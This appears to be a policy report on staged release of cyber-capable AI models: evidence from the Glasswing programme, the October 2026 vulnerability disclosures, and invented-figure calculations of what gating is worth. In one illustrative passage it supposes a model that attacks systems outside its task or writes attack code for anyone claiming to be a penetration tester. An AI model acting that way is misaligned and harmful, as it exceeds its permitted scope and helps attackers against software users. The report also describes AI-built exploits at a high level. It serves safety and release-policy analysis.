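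If so, companies without access benefited as well, because experienced people started checking their code. But the numbers are small. Researchers who had specialised in the Glasswing firms each reported about one fewer flaw in those firms' software every two years. Some of that fall may have started before April, because their reports on Glasswing software had been falling since 2025. Meanwhile, outsiders' total reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had found nothing in 2024.

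The evidence on attacks is mixed. Compared with the Chinese firms, the share of the Glasswing firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. But the number of exploited flaws didn't change compared with the large firms outside China. The share can fall without any reduction in attacks. If attackers exploit two flaws out of 100, and the company then discloses another 100 that nobody was attacking, the share halves while the number of exploited flaws stays the same.

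Mosk accepts this and doesn't claim to have shown that Glasswing prevented attacks. The Glasswing firms had only about four flaws a month that attackers were already using before disclosure, so even a large fall would be hard to detect in six months. Before the launch, attackers had also probably prepared many of the exploits they used that summer. The study does support the conclusion that companies removed many flaws attackers weren't using yet, and that publishing the fixes didn't cause a large rise in attacks.

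### Would an open-weight Mythos have been fine?

Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 28 August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A few weeks later, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would look like an acceleration of existing trends. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the same capability threshold and that little had changed in the month since its release.

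Comparing the models is reasonable, since GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. But Lambert's conclusion about April doesn't follow, because by the time attackers downloaded GLM-5.3 in late August, Mozilla, Microsoft and the others had spent months repairing flaws that would still have been there in April. A quiet September could mean that the model wasn't very dangerous, or that the flaws most useful to attackers had already been fixed.

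By then, installing fixes may have been a bigger problem for defenders than finding flaws. In September, the software blog jyn.dev argued that defenders were running out of time because a smaller version, GLM-5.3-flash, could run on roughly $5,000 to $15,000 of hardware. Some critical systems can't be updated without careful planning or a technician on site. A fixed version of Linux also doesn't protect a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012, according to the post.

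Lambert returned to the question on 30 October, after a week of alarming disclosures, in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). He still largely stands by his earlier argument but says he is "nervous about it". He expects an expensive change in how companies maintain software, and no longer thinks "fine" is quite the right word for it. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability without predicting catastrophe.

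He does defend his impression that others had exaggerated. He quotes Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, who said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos. Wiblin has since become less sure, and in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* he puts himself at 50/50 on that question.

Lambert also discusses an exploit that Epoch AI made with GLM-5.3. It was a website that let an attacker steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, without the visitor clicking anything. Lambert uses it to show that a working exploit is only one part of an attack, since the attacker also has to get people to visit the website. Needing visitors makes the exploit less useful against a particular person, but criminals have long known how to attract them with advertisements and fake emails.

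The exploit is also worrying because Firefox updates automatically and was among the programs that defenders had worked on hardest, with Mythos Preview and with older models. If a downloadable model could still produce a working attack on it, software that got less attention is probably in a worse state. The closed period left something for attackers to use, though Mozilla's repairs may still have helped, because the same search might have produced ten exploits in April.

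### The disclosures of October 2026

Security workers called the month "Black October" after several serious vulnerabilities became public within about a week. The security company Hacktron followed up on them at the end of the month in an article, *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on*.

| Problem | When a fix or block was available | What attackers are known to have done |
|---|---|---|
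| PHP2Shell, two flaws in the programming language PHP | 21 October | Broad attempts, and control of 24 firewalls |
| A flaw in Brotli, a program that decompresses data | 21 October | Some exploitation, with few public details |
| Four flaws in Plex Media Server | Early August | Installed software that mines cryptocurrency or relays traffic |
| A flaw in GitLab, a platform for developing software | 21 October | Nothing reported |
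| An earlier flaw in GitLab | 12 October | Attacks, including on the Linux project Alpine |
| Compromised keys at eMudhra, which certifies websites | 17 October | Nothing confirmed |

These incidents don't share a single cause. Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that they differ in nature, scale and timing, and that people discussing them also counted a supply-chain attack that began in April. A rise in disclosures doesn't necessarily mean that attacks have increased.

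The best-documented case is PHP2Shell, which could let an attacker take over a web server remotely. PHP runs around 70% of websites by some estimates. People had noticed some of the underlying weaknesses years earlier but couldn't turn them into a working attack. Researchers at the security company Calif built one in early August, using their own expertise and frontier AI tools from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*, which relays a WIRED report. OpenAI and Google-owned Wiz later found the flaws independently, also with AI.

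Defenders using closed or in-house models made the discoveries behind the most famous incident of the month, so that part of the surge looks more like a result of restricted access than a failure of it. Nobody has shown that the release of GLM-5.3 caused the surge, although defenders may have hurried because they knew attackers had a capable model too.

About 11 weeks passed between Calif's first exploits and the official fix. Sundararajan reports in *Black October* that details leaked before the fix was ready and that volunteers did much of the repair work. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the public announcement. After the announcement, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and eventually millions. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution.

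About nine hours before the announcement, Cloudflare began blocking malicious requests before they reached its customers' websites. This helps shorten the patch gap because one company can protect many websites while their owners update. It doesn't help servers that aren't behind such a service.

Installing the fix was harder. GitLab's *PHP2Shell* (2026) lists new official releases for PHP 8.2 and later, but users of PHP 8.1 or older had to rely on their Linux supplier or adapt the code themselves. Some versions that the Linux company Red Hat had retired would get no fix. Even for supported versions, administrators had to find, update and restart every server and software package that included PHP.

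By 24 October, the PHP Foundation said it had seen no successful attacks. Two days later, a security company reported that attackers had combined PHP2Shell with another flaw to take control of 24 firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The company found signs of AI-assisted tools but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit. Successful attacks seem rare because each exploit has to suit the server it targets. Hacktron found that frontier models could adapt an exploit to a new target in hours, while the open models it tested couldn't. Hacktron expects that difference to shrink.

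Plex is a simpler example of how fixes can fail to protect people. The company published its fixes in early August, before anyone could download GLM-5.3, but attackers were still exploiting the flaws in October on machines whose owners hadn't installed the fixes.

### Two explanations for the lack of visible harm

The October attacks were serious for their victims but far from the disaster some people had predicted. This fits the view that the closed period worked. Defenders used Mythos Preview to remove many of the easiest targets, so attackers found less to attack when they got a comparable model.

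It fits the opposite view just as well. Attackers may already have had more flaws than they could use, and been held back by the work of choosing victims, avoiding detection and making money. Mosk's finding that attackers didn't exploit the additional disclosures is consistent with this. If this view is right, releasing Mythos with open weights in April might have added fairly little harm. AISI also tested Mythos Preview only on weakly secured networks and left defended ones for later, so its ability to attack a well-run company was never clear.

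Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had published the weights in April, so counting attacks in 2026 can't show whether the repairs mattered. Researchers could approximate the comparison by giving GLM-5.3 the versions of Firefox, Windows and Linux that people were using in early April, and then the versions from late August, with the same budget for each. They would have to block access to later fixes and discard any exploit that depends on a fix the model has memorised. If GLM-5.3 produced many more working attacks on the April versions, that would be strong evidence that the repairs mattered. If it did about equally well on both, either the repairs had missed the flaws it could use or there were too many flaws for the repairs to make a difference.

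The same test would work on software that Glasswing partners didn't repair. New versions of any program can become safer for ordinary reasons, so if the partners' repairs helped, the improvement should be larger in the programs they worked on.

That would measure how many opportunities attackers lost, but not whether they would have used them. To estimate the latter, security companies could check how often attackers now try flaws that defenders fixed between April and August. Frequent attempts on up-to-date machines would suggest that the fixes are stopping real attacks. If attackers almost never try these flaws, even on old machines where they would work, the danger was probably overstated. Attackers may try a flaw only because the fix revealed it, so flaws that attackers demonstrably found on their own would provide better evidence.

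Software companies could also publish how many of their users had installed the important fixes by 28 August. A company that fixed 1,000 flaws but got the fixes to only 30% of its customers did much less with the closed period than one that fixed 300 and got the fixes to nearly everyone. Anthropic's partners could say how many of the 10,000 flaws are still unfixed, without identifying them.

It is also still early, because Mosk's records of attacks end on 28 October, two months after the release of GLM-5.3. The records give the date an attack was publicly reported, which may be long after it began. For the Glasswing firms, the first evidence of exploitation has typically appeared on the day a flaw became public, but the median delay was 175 days for exploited flaws in Chinese products, many of them routers and cameras. Attacks on such devices using GLM-5.3 since September may not appear in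 the records until 2027.

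## Calculating what staging is still worth

A developer that expects a comparable model to be downloadable within months has to decide whether restricting access to its own is still worthwhile. It can add up the benefits of staging, which delays misuse, gives defenders time to repair software, and lets the developer find faults while it can still correct or stop the model.

The size of each benefit depends on T, the number of months until a comparable model, either the developer's own or a rival's, can be downloaded. The first benefit stops growing at T, because attackers can then use the downloadable model. Repairs made before T remain in place afterward. Finding faults is still useful after a rival releases a comparable model, as long as the developer has kept its own weights private.

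### Four cases over six months

The following illustrative calculation uses invented figures. It covers six months and measures harm in units, where one unit could be the damage from a typical ransomware attack.

Suppose misuse would cause 10 units of harm a month if anyone could use the model, and gating prevents 80% of that. Gating then prevents 8 units a month until T and none afterwards.

Suppose also that existing software flaws would let attackers do 200 units of harm once they have a comparable model. Defenders with early access repair some of these flaws first. If the unrepaired share halves every six months, repairs made by month T prevent 200 × (1 − 2^(−T/6)) units of later harm, or 100 units when T = 6.

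Finally, suppose the developer prevents 5 units of harm a month by correcting faults in its model. Half of this harm comes from faults that only this model has, such as a tendency to attack systems outside its task. The other half comes from faults that comparable models share, such as writing attack code for anyone who claims to be a penetration tester. Correcting a shared fault stops helping once attackers can download another model that has it, so after a rival's open release the corrections prevent only 2.5 units a month. The corrections count as zero after the developer publishes its own weights, although some users would install a corrected version.

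| Case | Misuse delayed | Repairs | Faults corrected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comparable release for six months | 48 | 100 | 30 | 178 |
| A rival's open model at month three | 24 | 58.6 | 22.5 | 105.1 |
| The developer's own weights after three weeks (0.69 months) | 5.5 | 15.3 | 3.5 | 24.3 |
| A rival's open model on day one | 0 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Repairs are the largest part of the total whenever defenders have time to make any. The repair rate is assumed, but it is not unreasonable. At that rate, repairs remove about 29% of the later harm in three months. Before they had Mythos Preview, the firms in Mosk's study fixed 28% of reported flaws within 90 days. However, that 28% refers to fixes the companies had released, which customers install later.

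The date of the first open release matters much more than who makes it. The total would be 97.6 if the developer published its own weights at month three, and 105.1 if a rival published its own then.

Six months is a fairly optimistic value of T for hacking, because AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months. The lag starts when the first closed model reaches the capability, so a developer whose model arrives three months later may have only one to four months left.

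The third case uses the three weeks Mistral planned for Large 4. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights came out after 23 days, which would raise the total to about 27. But that assumes nobody could already download a comparable model. Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models* quotes Mistral's Arthur Mensch claiming that Large 4 was ahead of Chinese models in some areas, including cyber. If he was wrong and GLM-5.3 was comparable, the closed period was worth only about 2 units, all from faults specific to Large 4.

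### The value of being able to change your mind

The third benefit exists because a developer can publish weights later but can't take them back. Economists use the term quasi-option value for what someone gains by delaying an irreversible decision until they know more. The idea comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974).

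OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that someone could clear for farming. Keeping the forest is worth 320 if it turns out to contain valuable genetic information and 60 if it doesn't. Clearing it later is worth 140 either way. An owner who waits to find out can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second, while an owner who decides today has to commit to one choice for both.

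The same reasoning applies to weights. Suppose publishing a model is worth 20 units to its users, but there is a 10% chance that it has a fault that would cause 100 units of harm. Publishing today is worth 20 − 10 = 10 units on average. Now suppose the developer first tests the model for a month. Users lose 3 units because of the delay, but the tests are certain to reveal the fault if there is one. If the developer cancels the release when it finds the fault, waiting is worth 0.9 × 20 − 3 = 15 units on average.

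If the tests catch the fault only half the time, waiting is worth 11 units, barely more than publishing today. If the developer will publish whatever it finds, waiting is worth 7, which is less than publishing today. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) explains that postponing a decision has value only if the decision-maker will learn something and can still act on it. A preview therefore adds no such value if nobody uses it or if the developer has made an unbreakable promise to publish.

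An irreversible step can still be the right choice. If the chance of the fault were 1%, publishing today would be worth 19 units and waiting would be worth 16.8. Similarly, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that developing land immediately can be the best choice even if more information is coming.

They also consider information that people can get only by taking the irreversible step. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth exploiting. Similarly, some faults in a model may become apparent only when thousands of outsiders have the weights, which is an argument for publishing something. But a developer can often learn much of this by publishing a smaller version first, or by letting auditors examine the full model on the developer's computers. Tse and colleagues think auditors need full access to an open-weight model's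 weights and internal states anyway.

Quasi-option value is easy to count twice. The OECD warns against adding it to the other benefits, because a proper comparison of the choices includes it. The 5 units a month above already represent the harm that corrections prevent, so the developer shouldn't add a further sum for flexibility.

### Slow repairs and leaks

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the new totals.

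| Assumption | No comparable release | Rival at month three | Own weights after three weeks | Rival on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 178 | 105 | 24 | 15 |
| Unrepaired share halves every three months | 228 | 147 | 38 | 15 |
| Unrepaired share halves every twelve months | 137 | 78 | 17 | 15 |
| No repair reaches users in the first month | 166 | 88 | 9 | 15 |
| Gating prevents 50% of misuse, not 80% | 160 | 96 | 22 | 15 |

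A late start to repairs reduces the value of a short closed period the most. If no fix reaches users in the first month, three weeks of early access is worth 9 units instead of 24. The lower figure is probably more realistic, given how slowly most fixes reach users.

Doubling the speed of repair adds 50 units over six months, slightly more than gating adds by delaying misuse. A developer therefore shouldn't keep its vetted group tiny just to avoid leaks. If admitting many more defenders doubled the speed of repair but meant that gating prevented only 50% of misuse, the six-month total would still rise from 178 to 210.

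A leak of the weights is more serious than a leaked account, because it has the same effect as publishing them. If there is a 10% chance of such a leak at month three, the expected total falls from 178 to about 170.

The developer won't know T in advance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, allows for this by working out the probability that chosen defenders deploy their protection before attackers get a substitute and before the model becomes public. If both events happen at constant average rates, the probability is

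μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' rate, λ is the attackers' rate and τ is the length of the closed period in years. Commey's illustrative rates are 2.5 and 0.95 a year, so defenders take about five months on average and attackers a little over a year. With those rates, the probability is about 60% for a six-month closed period and 13% for three weeks.

A longer period can't make up for very slow defenders. If μ is 0.5 and λ is 4, the probability is 11% after a year, and extending the period indefinitely would hardly increase it.

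Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, tried to calculate the best length for the Mythos Preview closed period. They used a game in which the developer chooses how long to withhold the model from attackers, and then a defender and an attacker race in weekly steps to patch or exploit software flaws. The best period in this game was 24 weeks, and it got shorter as the assumed penalty for delay rose.

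That result is less precise than it looks. With one flaw in the game instead of two, the best period was 12 weeks. Landolt and colleagues also estimated what each AI model can do using five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1. Most importantly, the game leaves out the possibility that the attacker gets a comparable model from someone else before the developer releases its own, such as a rival's open release in week ten, which would make a 24-week plan obsolete.

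### The cost of keeping people out

The totals so far leave out the harm to legitimate users whom gating excludes, and some of that harm is also irreversible. If a hospital is hacked because it couldn't use the model to check its systems, its patients won't get their privacy back. The OECD describes a similar problem in climate policy, where waiting for better information avoids spending that may prove unnecessary but allows more warming in the meantime.

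Suppose each month of excluding these users subtracts 10 units. Six months of gating then subtracts 60, which reduces the first total from 178 to 118. If a rival publishes a comparable model at month three and the developer keeps gating until month six, 45 of the 105 units remain. If the developer instead opens its API to everyone at month three, 75 remain. In the calculation, opening early preserves 30 units and loses nothing, because attackers no longer need the developer's model and the developer can still correct it.

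If the rival's model is available on day one, six months of gating gives 15 − 60 = −45 units. The developer would do better to offer the model to everyone through its API and keep the 15 units.

Keeping the weights private also hurts legitimate users who need to run the model themselves. After a rival's open release, private weights prevent 2.5 units of harm a month. If they also deprive legitimate users of 3 units of benefit a month, publishing is the better choice, at least on these figures.

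The developer should compare the harm from exclusion with the benefit of gating for one more month, because it can't change the months that have already passed. When no comparable model is available, gating prevents about 30 units of harm in the first month and 20 in the sixth, when fewer flaws remain to repair. Opening access early would make sense only if a month of exclusion did more harm than gating prevented.

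The developer has a commercial interest in the result of this calculation. Commey points out that restricted access protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anyone safer. An open release can help a company set a technical standard while other people suffer the harm from misuse. The developer should leave its revenue out of the calculation, and someone outside the company should check the estimates.

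### A rule for reviews

A developer should repeat the calculation whenever a rival publishes weights that may be comparable. Commey suggests three other triggers: a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to deploy promised repairs. At each review, the developer should answer four questions about each restricted capability.

1. Can attackers now download a model that does the same task about as well? Downloading may not be enough. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, so T may arrive later for amateurs than for a government, unless a hosting company offers them the model cheaply.
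2. How much later harm will next month's repairs prevent if access stays restricted? The developer should count fixes that users are likely to install, and ignore flaws that defenders have only reported.
3. How much harm did last month's corrections to the model prevent, and which of those faults does the rival's model share?
4. Whom did the gate turn away last month, and what would they have done with the model?

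The developer should stay at the current stage if nobody can download a comparable model and another month of restricted access would prevent more harm than it causes.

The developer should widen API access to a particular capability, and only that one, if attackers can download a comparable model or if gating now does more harm than it prevents. Because the developer still has the weights, it can narrow access again if the comparison turns out to be wrong.

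The developer should publish the weights only if keeping them private for another month would do more harm than good. This will rarely be true before a comparable model is downloadable, because publishing would end the first two benefits. Whatever the calculation shows, the final weights must also meet a safety limit that the developer set in advance.

Suppose the invented figures hold and excluded users lose 10 units a month. At the end of month two, another month of gating would prevent about 25 units, so the developer keeps access gated. At month three, a rival publishes a comparable model. Gating now prevents nothing, so the developer opens its API to everyone but withholds the weights. By month six, the developer finds so few new faults that its corrections prevent only half a unit a month, while users who need their own copies lose 2. It can then publish the weights, provided they meet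 the limit.

That limit can depend on how prepared people are. Tse and colleagues argue that the same capability may be acceptable or not depending on how much harm society can absorb when it is released. A model too dangerous to publish in June might be acceptable in December if hospitals and power companies have installed the important fixes by then.

### What the calculation leaves out

Rare catastrophic harm could outweigh everything else. If publishing a model created a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that did a million units of harm, the expected harm would be 1,000 units, more than five times the highest total in the first table. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected harm would be 10 units. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart, so the calculation is nearly useless for a capability such as helping someone make a pathogen. A fixed limit is safer for such a capability,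 and the developer shouldn't treat large losses from excluding users as a reason to relax it.

A single T also leaves out differences between attackers. A government may steal the weights or train its own substitute, while a small hospital has to wait for something it can download. If so, gating may delay defenders more than the most capable attackers. Amateur attackers, by contrast, may have no substitute until someone publishes one. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities, including how long sophisticated attackers and defenders each take to get a substitute.

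These gaps make it risky to rely on any one set of inputs. Commey compared four release policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders followed by publication in 31%, lasting restrictions in 18%, and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. But the share for lasting restrictions varied from 8% to 32% depending on how widely Commey let the assumptions range. A developer should try several plausible values for its inputs and see whether its decision changes.

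The calculation also covers only one developer. When that developer publishes its weights, T arrives for every other developer with a comparable model. If one of them is three months into a six-month closed period, the value of its staging falls from 178 units to 105. The publishing developer causes this loss of 73 units, but its own calculation leaves it out. Before choosing a date, it should at least ask whether defenders elsewhere are still repairing flaws that its model could find.
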